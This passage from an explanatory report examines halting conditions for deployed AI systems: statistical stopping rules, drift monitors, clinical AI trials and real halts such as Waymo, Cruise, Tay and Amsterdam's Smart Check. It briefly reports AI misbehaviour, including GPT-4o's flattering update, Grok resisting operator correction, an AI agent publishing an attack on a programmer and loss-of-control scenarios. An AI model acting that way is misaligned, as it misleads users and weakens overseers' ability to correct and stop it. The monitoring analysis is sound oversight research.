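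This discretion resembles the "may consider" wording that makes AI companies' frameworks weak, but the safeguards around it are different. The committee is independent of the people running the trial, and the boundary is written down before the data arrive, so anyone who overrides it has to explain why. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for trial protocols, asks researchers to state their stopping guidelines, who will see the interim results and who makes the final decision. Trials have not always had stopping rules. When Pocock surveyed cancer trials in the 1970s, 33 of 40 had analysed their results midway, but 22 of the 38 that answered the question about stopping rules had none.

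### A rule for continuous monitoring

Pocock thought that checking after every patient was unrealistic because trial staff would be "too busy to maintain a constant vigil". For a chatbot, a computer can check after every conversation. The mathematics dates from 1945, when Abraham Wald described a test that can be repeated after each new observation. Manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, but it was never widely used in medicine.

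Suppose a provider tolerates 1 serious harm per 100,000 conversations and considers 3 unacceptable. (Both numbers are invented, and no statistical method can choose them. At a million conversations a day, this provider would be tolerating ten serious harms daily.) Let n be the number of conversations so far, in hundreds of thousands, and k the number of harms. If harms happen independently at a rate of r per 100,000 conversations, the probability of exactly k harms is

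(rn)^k · e^(−rn) / k!

Dividing this probability at the unacceptable rate (r = 3) by the same probability at the tolerated rate (r = 1) gives the likelihood ratio:

3^k · e^(−2n)

This ratio is how many times more probable the record is under the unacceptable rate than under the tolerated rate. It starts at 1. Each harm triples it, and every 100,000 conversations without harm divide it by about 7.4. The provider stops the system when the ratio reaches 20.

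The number 20 comes from an argument about gambling. Someone who starts with $1 and plays only fair games will, on average, still have $1 at any later time. If they had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, they could plan to quit at that point and would average more than $1, which is impossible in a fair game. When harms occur at the tolerated rate, the likelihood ratio behaves like this gambler's money. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the system runs and however often anyone checks, a result known as Ville's inequality. For these particular rates the chance is even lower, about 3.5%, because the harm that triggers the halt usually raises the ratio well above 20.

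| Conversations so far | Harms expected at the tolerated rate | Harms expected at the unacceptable rate | Harms at which the provider stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 200,000 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 30 | 21 |

At the unacceptable rate, the logarithm of the ratio rises by 3·ln 3 − 2, or about 1.3, per 100,000 conversations. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3, which takes roughly 230,000 conversations, and about 7 people are seriously harmed in that time. Allowing for the overshoot, the average is closer to 260,000 conversations and 8 people harmed.

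One weakness that a provider would need to fix is that the rule is slow, or may never act at all, when the true rate lies between the two that the provider chose. At 2 harms per 100,000 conversations, it takes more than 1.5 million conversations on average to halt the system, and over 30 people are harmed in that time. Below about 1.8, the ratio tends to fall, and the system could run forever at well above the tolerated rate. *Trial Sequential Analysis* suggests that a similar problem is one reason trials rarely used Wald's test.

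The other weakness is that the rule responds slowly after a good record. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations at the tolerated rate, with 10 harms. The ratio will have fallen to about 1/8,000. If an update then triples the harm rate, it will take more than 900,000 further conversations, and nearly 30 more harms, for the ratio to reach 20. Starting a new count with every update would avoid this delay, but each count carries its own risk of a false halt, up to 5%, so after ten updates the total risk could reach 40%.

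The data that triggers a halt also makes the harm look worse than it is, because the provider stops when the count is unusually high. In a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect was 0.35, but the estimates averaged 0.53 in trials that found a significant effect. A better estimate of the system's danger would therefore use fresh data as well as the data that triggered the halt.

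### Counting victims is slow

It may be acceptable for about eight people to be harmed before the evidence is certain enough to halt the system if the harm is a wrong bill that the supplier can refund. If the harm is a death, it is hard to defend a rule that cannot halt the system before the third death and usually takes several more. The provider can halt at a ratio of 5 instead of 20, which reduces the average number of people harmed from about eight to between four and five but carries up to a 20% chance of halting a system that is performing as it should. No threshold reduces the number to zero, because the rule only counts people who have already been harmed.

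The count will also be incomplete. If the provider learns of only a third of serious harms, a system causing harm at the unacceptable rate will produce as many reports as a fully reported system at the tolerated rate. The provider would then have at most a 5% chance of ever stopping the unacceptable system.

Late reports do similar damage. Pocock noted that a tumour can take weeks to respond to treatment, so more patients enter a trial before the earlier results are known. An AI service grows much faster than a trial. If it handles a million conversations a day and causes harm at the unacceptable rate, a one-month delay means about 900 people are harmed before the first reports arrive.

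For irreversible harm, the provider must therefore count something that happens earlier and more often. Suppose the chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers for every person seriously harmed, and most of those answers are never acted on. The tolerated rate of dangerous answers is then 1 per 1,000 conversations, and the unacceptable rate is 3 per 1,000. The same formula applies, with n now in thousands. The provider stops after about 2,600 conversations and 8 dangerous answers, when there is less than a 10% chance that anyone has been seriously hurt. Reviewers who read 500 conversations a day would reach that point in five or six days.

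This works only while the early sign still tracks the harm. A filter that removes the crudest dangerous answers but leaves the subtle, convincing ones would lower the count without protecting many people. The provider therefore has to keep comparing the sign with actual injuries, even if there are few.

Seeing no harm is weak evidence that harm is rare unless the number of conversations is large. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in N conversations is e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So after N conversations without harm, one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/N, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To show before launch that its chatbot causes fewer than 1 serious harm per 100,000 conversations, a provider would need 300,000 harmless test conversations, with testers who behave like real users.

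### Detecting trouble when outcomes are unknown

These calculations all assume that somebody finds out whether each case went wrong. Verified outcomes, called labels in machine learning, are often missing. If a hospital's model predicts which patients will fall ill over the next two years, nobody can yet know whether this week's predictions are right. Several recent methods try to provide a warning without labels.

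Most triggers look for distribution shift, a change in the cases a system receives compared with those its developers trained or tested it on. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes one such shift, in a study of Google's mammogram-reading system. Researchers first tested the system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, where it found more cancers than the first human reader. They then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The live cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold for flagging a mammogram.

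But many shifts are harmless. If the electricity supplier's customers start asking more about solar panels, the chatbot may answer those questions well, and an alarm would be a nuisance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises earlier methods for raising false alarms in such cases. Its own method, D3M, builds on work that tracks disagreement between models. The idea is that models which performed equally well on old cases will start to contradict each other on new cases that the old data did not prepare them for. D3M needs no labels, and the paper proves that it detects deterioration from a limited number of cases if the change in the data meets certain assumptions.

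The method in *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild changes in the incoming cases and raises an alarm for harmful ones. It also helps diagnose whether the new cases are too unlike the old ones for the system to adapt or the right answers have changed (concept shift).

Two other methods treat monitoring as a continuous statistical test, much like the likelihood-ratio rule. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses "testing by betting", which applies the gambler's argument to a model's error rate, because false alarms can set off expensive countermeasures. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) compares a model's current losses with those under normal conditions. It limits the probability of a false alarm and tries to raise correct alarms sooner. Both methods provide guarantees about false alarms.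 It is harder to guarantee how quickly an alarm will come, and the betting method can do so only under some conditions.

Concept shift limits what anyone can detect without labels. Suppose the supplier changes its prices on 1 January and nobody updates the chatbot. Customers ask the same questions as before, and the chatbot gives the same answers with the same confidence, so nothing in the questions or answers reveals that the answers are now wrong. Someone has to check at least a sample of them against the new prices, as the supplier's reviewers do every day. Drift detectors are probably most useful for showing reviewers where to look first.

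### Stopping rules in clinical AI studies

Medical researchers have already used published stopping rules for AI. One of the clearest comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. For half the women in the trial, software first scored the mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The danger was that a single reader would miss cancers.

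The most direct measure of that danger is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Counting them takes at least two years, so the researchers chose an earlier sign, the number of cancers found at screening. The existing programme found about 5 per 1,000 women. If the rate in the AI group fell to 3 per 1,000, the researchers could halt the trial. They calculated that they needed 80,000 women to have a better than 80% chance of ruling out that worst case.

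When the trial reached that number, radiologists had found 244 cancers among 39,996 women in the AI group (6.1 per 1,000) and 203 among 40,024 women in the other group (5.1 per 1,000). The low end of the margin of error for the AI group was 5.4 per 1,000, far above 3 per 1,000. The trial continued, and radiologists had 44% less reading work in the AI group.

Lång and colleagues fixed the measurement, the threshold and the sample size in advance, so chance was very unlikely to decide the outcome. But the rule did little to protect the women in the trial. At exactly 3 cancers detected per 1,000 women, radiologists would have found about 120 cancers in the AI group instead of the usual 200. About 80 women would have had a cancer missed before the analysis, and even then the rule permitted a halt but did not require one. The analysis also came after four-fifths of the planned 100,000 women had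 joined.

The researchers had a faster indicator, the share of women called back for further tests. Throughout the trial they checked that it did not drop below its earlier level of 2.1%, since a drop could mean that radiologists were missing cancers. But they monitored the rate for both groups combined, so a fall in the AI group would have shown up at only half its true size.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a reassuring final result, a 12% lower rate of cancer diagnoses in the years after AI-supported screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that this reduction was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. The trial's designers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, rather than that it was better.

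For a chatbot, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used a different kind of rule. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system built on the Gemini 2.5 Pro model, up to five days before seeing a doctor. Another doctor watched each conversation live over a shared screen. That doctor had instructions to interrupt in any of four situations:

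- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress caused by the interaction
- potential for clinical harm, in the doctor's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

A single occurrence of any of these situations can justify a halt before anyone is hurt. The doctor also spoke to every patient straight afterwards to correct any errors. This is about as much protection as a halting condition can give, but it requires one doctor per conversation, which no service with millions of users could provide.

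The doctors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. By the rule of three, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3 in 100. The rate could be higher among the general public, because the researchers excluded mental health complaints and clinic staff had screened out patients who needed emergency care.

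## What has stopped deployed AI systems in practice?

The Swedish and Boston researchers never had to stop anything, so nobody learned how well their rules would have worked. *The Law of Stop* has evidence about real halts. For that study, Perez reviewed the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI.

### How often anything stopped

The version Perez used, from May 2026, lists 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400. Each model read a summary of the incident and up to eight reports about it, without seeing the other's answers, and answered three questions:

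- Was the AI system central to the harm?
- What, if anything, stopped the system?
- If nothing did, could something have stopped it?

The first question removed 187 incidents, leaving 1,213. When the models disagreed, Perez decided the case personally or used rules written in advance. Any case that remained unclear counted against Perez's hypothesis that stops are rare.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. The other 241 ended in five ways:

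| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company withdrew or suspended it | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency ordered a halt | 58 | 24% |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

The automatic cut-off, which most people picture when they hear "kill switch", was the least common way of stopping a system. The agency orders include California's suspension of Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021 and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. The other 13 rested on private claims.

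Under Perez's strict definition, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child in a Silicon Valley shopping mall. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop. However, Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash, although that harm was just as complete. Perez also counts an Australian court's ruling on the automated "Robodebt" scheme, although the government had already stopped raising debts that way. Counting every prompt withdrawal would give more stops than Perez found.

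### How far to trust the numbers

The two models often disagreed, especially about what could have happened:

| Question | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Could something have stopped it? | 60% | 0.32 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck. It is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce:

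κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The answer to the second question was usually "nothing", so two coders guessing in the same proportions would have agreed about 63% of the time. The models agreed 80% of the time, which is 17 of the possible 37 points above chance, or a kappa of 0.46. Kappa for this question had been 0.77 in the last trial of the coding rules, on a small fresh sample, so the full database was harder to code than the trial suggested.

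The models also made mistakes when they agreed. Perez re-read 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which they had agreed, and changed the coding of five. Still, coding errors probably don't explain the main result. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% had no stop. If Perez had settled the close calls the other way, the overall share with no stop would have been about 86%.

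A bigger problem is that the database depends on public reports, so it favours recent and visible failures such as deepfakes. If a bank notices on the second day that its new loan scorer is faulty and quietly switches it off, there may be nothing to report. The 80% therefore applies to harms that became public, and the rate for all harmful systems could be much lower.

Other researchers have studied abandoned systems. According to Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022), one team examined 61 cancelled government projects in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) analyses 40 cases of organisations abandoning a harmful algorithm, and finds the same six phases in each campaign: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and "death". That sounds much more like a political fight than a rule taking effect. But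 collections of abandoned systems can't show how often harmful systems stay in use.

### Could something have stopped the others?

Perez found that in 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, somebody could have halted it with a switch or a legal power but did not. In the other 632, no such means existed, but someone could have created one.

Perez also recorded what was missing in those 632 incidents. In 506, the system could have been switched off, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require it. In the other 126, someone would have had to build the missing technology.

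The main example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. For years it influenced bail and sentencing decisions in parts of the United States. By 2016 journalists had documented racial disparities in its predictions, and defendants had challenged it in court. That year Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to keep using it at sentencing, subject to some cautions. Stopping its use would have been technically easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing it and deciding whether to suspend it, and better measurements of its errors would not have changed that.

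What was missing varied greatly with the kind of harm and with how independently the system acted:

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Kind of system** | | | |
| Not autonomous | 467 | 71 | 87% |
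| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

"Agent" here includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, as well as software that carries out tasks with little supervision. Of the 51 physical-harm cases with missing technology, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in connection with self-harm or medical advice.

The finding that the missing element was usually authority depends heavily on one classification rule. Perez told the models to treat harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, because victims mainly lacked a right to have the material removed. The gap could equally be called technical, since nobody can reliably screen such content before it spreads. Both models cited Perez's rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting those cases as technical gaps would cut the share missing authority from 80% to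 about 41%. The results for physical harm and for agents depend less on the rule, but they rest on few cases, and the models agreed less about how autonomous a system was than about what stopped it.

The same caution applies to the finding that more autonomous systems were more likely to be stopped. The share stopped was 18% for systems that were not autonomous, 23% for those that assisted a human decision and 32% for agents. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

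### What set off the halt?

Perez's categories record who or what stopped a system. They don't record whether anyone had written down in advance what evidence would lead to a stop. The 32 automatic cut-offs come closest, since somebody must have programmed the condition beforehand. For the rest, one has to look at individual cases. These six had quite different triggers:

| System | What set off the halt | Who decided | What stopped |
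|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Racist and antisemitic posts | Microsoft | The chatbot |
| Uber's self-driving cars, 2018 | A pedestrian's death | Uber | The test programme |
| Cruise's robotaxis, 2023 | A pedestrian's injury and a dispute over what Cruise disclosed | California | Driverless operation in the state |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check, 2023 | Inability to rule out discrimination | A city alderman | Any extension of the pilot |
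| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 2025 | Excessive flattery and agreement | OpenAI | The update |
| Waymo's robotaxis, 2026 | Repeated entry into construction zones | California, then Waymo elsewhere | Driverless freeway rides |

Tay and Uber are the simplest cases because the failures were serious and obvious without a statistical threshold. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its release, and Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

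But a death does not always lead to a halt. In 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under a white lorry trailer that its cameras had failed to distinguish from a bright sky, killing the driver. A federal investigation and years of litigation followed, but Perez records no halt. Tesla had already sold Autopilot to customers, which probably made it harder to stop than Uber's test programme.

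California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. A halting condition that relies on a company's own reports may therefore fail if the company misrepresents what happened.

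### Waymo: stopped before anyone was hurt

California acted earlier with Waymo. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. The company said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

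A repeated failure triggered the halt. Waymo voluntarily paused freeway service in May, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). When the failure recurred in November, the DMV could point out that the corrective actions had not worked. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

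This halt was also narrower than Cruise's, since Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets. To resume freeway service, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV decides whether the evidence is good enough, but neither side has announced a numerical threshold, such as how many construction zones the cars must pass correctly.

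The DMV could act this way because Waymo needs its permission to operate. Most AI systems don't need a permit, so a regulator that noticed a similar run of near misses would often have nothing to suspend.

### GPT-4o: the ratings looked good

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

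OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released a model update and then withdrew it. Before launch, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick remedy. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

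OpenAI could roll the update back quickly because it still had the previous version and controlled every copy of the new one. But it does not mention setting in advance a level of complaints that would have required a rollback. The most obvious threshold, a fall in user ratings, might not have triggered one, because users tend to like agreeable answers and the update had been trained partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

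OpenAI later promised to block future launches over behaviour such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. The promise includes no criteria for withdrawing a model already in use.

### Amsterdam: a condition without a number

Amsterdam's case comes closest of the six to having a halting condition set beforehand. The city built an algorithm called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate for errors or fraud. An investigation can delay payments, and officials may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. The algorithm used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

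Amsterdam considered its welfare fraud algorithm fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of people in each group. In the first tests, on applications already received, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Most of that gap disappeared after the developers changed how much weight past cases had in the training data.

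When the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, the bias reversed: Dutch citizens were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the algorithm led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing the right applications to investigate. The city, however, reported better performance and fewer false alarms on openresearch.amsterdam, and called the bias analysis inconclusive.

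According to both accounts, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. The city said Smart Check could not meet, with certainty, the condition that it prevent unintended discrimination. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the developers had known since the early tests that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias.

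The condition was in place in advance, and the city had chosen how to measure it, but none of these accounts mentions a threshold. If women had been 5% more likely to be wrongly flagged instead of 22%, nobody could have told from the condition alone whether the project should stop. In its entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city promised to monitor fairness closely during the pilot but didn't say what result would end it.

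Two other features of the pilot probably mattered as much as the condition. First, it had an end date. The live trial was over by September, so the alderman only had to refuse an extension, not switch off a running system. Second, the person deciding had not built the system. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, much like the executives who kept spending on failing products. The alderman later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with so much bias. Two years earlier, the Dutch government had fallen over a childcare benefits scandal in which an algorithm had helped to wrongly accuse thousands of parents of fraud.

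One of the data scientists objected that the city had gone back to its caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased. The city's tests had shown that the caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. A fairness condition that applies only to the software can therefore stop a system without making the process fairer.

### Which triggers have a record of working?

Agencies and courts ordered 99 of the 241 stops, more than any other source. But something has to prompt an authority to act. The trigger was an injury for Cruise, a recurring fault for Waymo, and a demonstrated way around safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 after a government order. The orders show that outsiders can stop a system, but not that they do so reliably.

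Single grave events led to some of the best-known halts, but the Tesla crash did not lead to one. Perez's data provide little evidence that physical harm makes a stop more likely. Among systems with the same degree of autonomy, those that caused physical harm tended to be stopped less often, though the difference could be due to chance. The strict definition of a stop may explain some of this, since a fatal crash is usually over before anyone can intervene.

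The evidence that a failed test can stop a system comes from one pilot in one city, where the decision to stop was also politically convenient. Still, it shows that an organisation can give up a system it has spent years building because of a test result, without waiting for a scandal.

None of the six halts happened because a measured rate crossed a preset threshold, the kind of rule the electricity supplier adopted. Such rules may still work. Companies may often roll back faulty updates when an error count rises, before the public notices, and the database would miss most of those halts, including the ones that worked best.

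## Which harms do the usual triggers miss?

Most of those halts began with a specific event, such as a crash, a racist post or a failed test. Some harms never produce such an event, or produce one too late. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) looked for these gaps by writing criteria for AI incidents and applying them to ten real cases.

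Their question was when an AI incident needs an international response, not when anyone should switch a system off. They began with 27 candidate criteria from AI regulation, incident databases and fields such as health and finance, and settled on eight. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? If not, discard it.
2. Is the system used in an excluded field, such as defence? (The framework itself excludes none.)
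3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights, or has a developer lost control of a system? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has the harm reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
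6. Has the harm reached a second country, or does containing it require another country's help? If so, escalate.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. Was this a near miss that could have been severe, from a fault that other systems may share? If so, send an alert. If not, discard it.

Escalation mobilises an international response, while an alert only passes on information or offers support. The ten cases came out as follows:

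| Incident | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers' use of Claude Code against critical infrastructure | Escalate | Severity |
| Grok's sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Harm across borders |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Harm across borders |
| Russian military intelligence's AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | Combined severity |
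| Propaganda planted to contaminate chatbots' training data | Escalate | Combined severity |
| An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent's published attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Hazard that could grow |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets | Discard | Military use |
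| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |

This was a structured walkthrough, not an experiment. The people who designed the criteria also chose and judged the cases, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They also departed from their own rules at least once. They discarded the targeting case, by their own estimate the gravest of the ten, because it was military, although the framework excludes no field. The exercise is good evidence of how a sensible-looking rule can fail, but it can't show how often that happens.

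Much of it also applies to halting. An unnecessary report does little harm, whereas an unnecessary halt takes a service away from everyone who uses it, so a halting condition can reasonably require more evidence. But both kinds of rule depend on someone noticing and measuring a harm. The questions about borders don't apply to halting, because a provider has the same reason to stop a harmful system whether its victims live in one country or several. Without those questions, two of the five escalated cases might not have escalated.

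### Waiting for confirmed harm

Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The developer may discover the theft within hours, but it can't see what the thieves do with the model. By the time anyone connects a death to the stolen copy, a report can no longer prevent it. The EU AI Act has a similar weakness because it defines a serious incident mostly by outcomes such as death or serious damage to health.

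Gomez and colleagues propose automatic notification for the three events in step 3, even if nobody has been hurt yet. They borrow the idea from the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report every case of smallpox or SARS to the World Health Organization. They would limit automatic notification to events where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

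Automatic notification would not have caught the ricin case. Indian police arrested a doctor over an alleged plot to use the poison, but no public evidence showed that AI had helped, so the case failed at step 1. If investigators had confirmed that a chatbot helped produce the ricin, step 3 would have escalated the case immediately. Gomez and colleagues wonder whether such cases should get a "hold for investigation" status instead of being discarded.

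The same list works less well as a set of halting conditions. If a model has helped someone make a weapon, its provider can restrict or withdraw the model. If a model has been stolen, switching off the official service doesn't stop the stolen copy. A developer that has lost control of a system may be unable to halt it, so someone else has to cut off its servers or its access to other systems. For theft and loss of control, an early trigger is useful mainly because it brings in people who can still act.

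### Many small harms that never add up

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter photos of other people. In late December 2025 many began asking it to undress women and children. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They conservatively estimate that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used a broader definition and estimated about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

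The researcher Genevieve Oh calculated an average of about 6,700 images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Gomez and colleagues describe that average as the peak rate. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the nonprofit's estimate as 190 images a minute, or about 11,400 an hour, for 11 days. The two estimates use different definitions, so the true peak is unknown, but it was probably well above 6,700 an hour.

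X handled complaints one at a time. A 23-year-old student found that strangers had used Grok to put her in a bikini and then to replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the images and got no answer. When she reported a different post by one of the same users, X replied that it broke no rules. On the scale that Gomez and colleagues used, each image might rate a 2 or 3, below the threshold of 4, so a rule applied to each image separately could let millions through.

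X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January and said the following week that it would stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website. Outside authorities have moved more slowly. By October 2026 the British regulator, Ofcom, had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X had broken the law. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect only in December (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*).

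As a remedy, Gomez and colleagues propose assessing incidents together if they share a cause and occur close enough in time. They suggest a window of about 30 days for a technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days for a shared setting or group of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different companies' models, because that takes longest to notice.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms must already add up computer failures that share a cause and fall within six months. A failure counts as major if it affects a critical service and crosses several thresholds. These include 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of 24 hours, effects in two member states and a cost of €100,000. A firm can find or estimate most of these numbers while the failure is still going on.

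Suppose the electricity supplier borrows the idea and halts the chatbot's billing answers if any customer loses more than €500 through a wrong answer. The chatbot then misreads one tariff, and every day 500 customers overpay by €12 each. No single loss comes near €500, so the rule never triggers. If those 500 customers account for 1% of the day's conversations, the reviewers' daily sample of 500 will include only about five of them, so the supplier's original rule usually won't trigger either.

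Suppose the supplier also adds up all losses from the same cause over the past 30 days, and halts if they exceed €100,000. The total grows by €6,000 a day and passes the limit on day 17, after 8,500 customers have overpaid. That is late, but under the other rule the fault would have continued indefinitely.

A grouped rule works only if people recognise the common cause. If the supplier's staff record half of these errors as "wrong tariff" and half as "wrong discount", each group adds €3,000 a day, so its 30-day total levels off at €90,000 and never triggers the halt. The Russian influence campaign posed a similar problem. Investigators connected its parts months or years after they occurred, when the proposed windows would have closed, and most of the parts had left no useful trace in any AI developer's systems. The parts shared an adversary, which is not one of the causes on the list.

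Financial losses are also easier to add up than humiliation. Gomez and colleagues report conflicting severity levels for the Grok images taken together. One passage puts the total at level 4 or 5, but their detailed results keep it at 3 because the higher levels describe tangible damage. In those results, the case escalates only because the harm crossed borders. The presence of children among the victims did not affect the score either, so the paper proposes rating harm to vulnerable groups more severely.

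A halting condition that copied the grouping and the severity scale, but not the border question, might therefore have left Grok running. A simple limit on the number of images would have worked better. Conger and colleagues found an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so even a very high limit of 100,000 would have triggered a halt within a day.

### Legal terms that nobody can measure

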